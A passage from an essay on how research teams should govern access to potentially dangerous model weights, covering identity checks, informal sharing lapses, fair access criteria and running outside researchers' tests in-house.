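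The protection this offers depends on what the owner checks. Approval can be automatic, in which case applicants do little more than fill in a form. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored model whose files were available to anyone who accepted its conditions. An email address is also weak evidence of identity. For dangerous material, a team should confirm the applicant's identity through their institution, ask what they plan to do, and get a written promise not to pass the files on. The owner can withdraw access later but can't delete copies that have already been downloaded.

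Informal sharing is easy to get wrong. Lermen and colleagues wrote that they would not release their weights, even privately, to anyone outside their group. Yet in the comments under the post, someone who had worked on the model offered access to a reader who had suggested an experiment. They first asked only whether the reader had some background in the field. The reader may have been trustworthy, but a written procedure would have required the team to decide beforehand who qualified for access and what they had to promise.

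The procedure for granting access should be fair to people without famous employers. If a team shares only with researchers it knows, its critics may be unable to check its work. The team could publish its criteria for access, explain refusals, and let an independent person review disputed requests.

If weights are too dangerous to share, the team can run other researchers' prompts or tests on its own machine and return only the results, with harmful details removed. This takes staff time, and the outside researchers have to trust that the team ran the right model. It also works only while the model exists, so a team that plans to delete its weights should announce a date and let others request tests before then.
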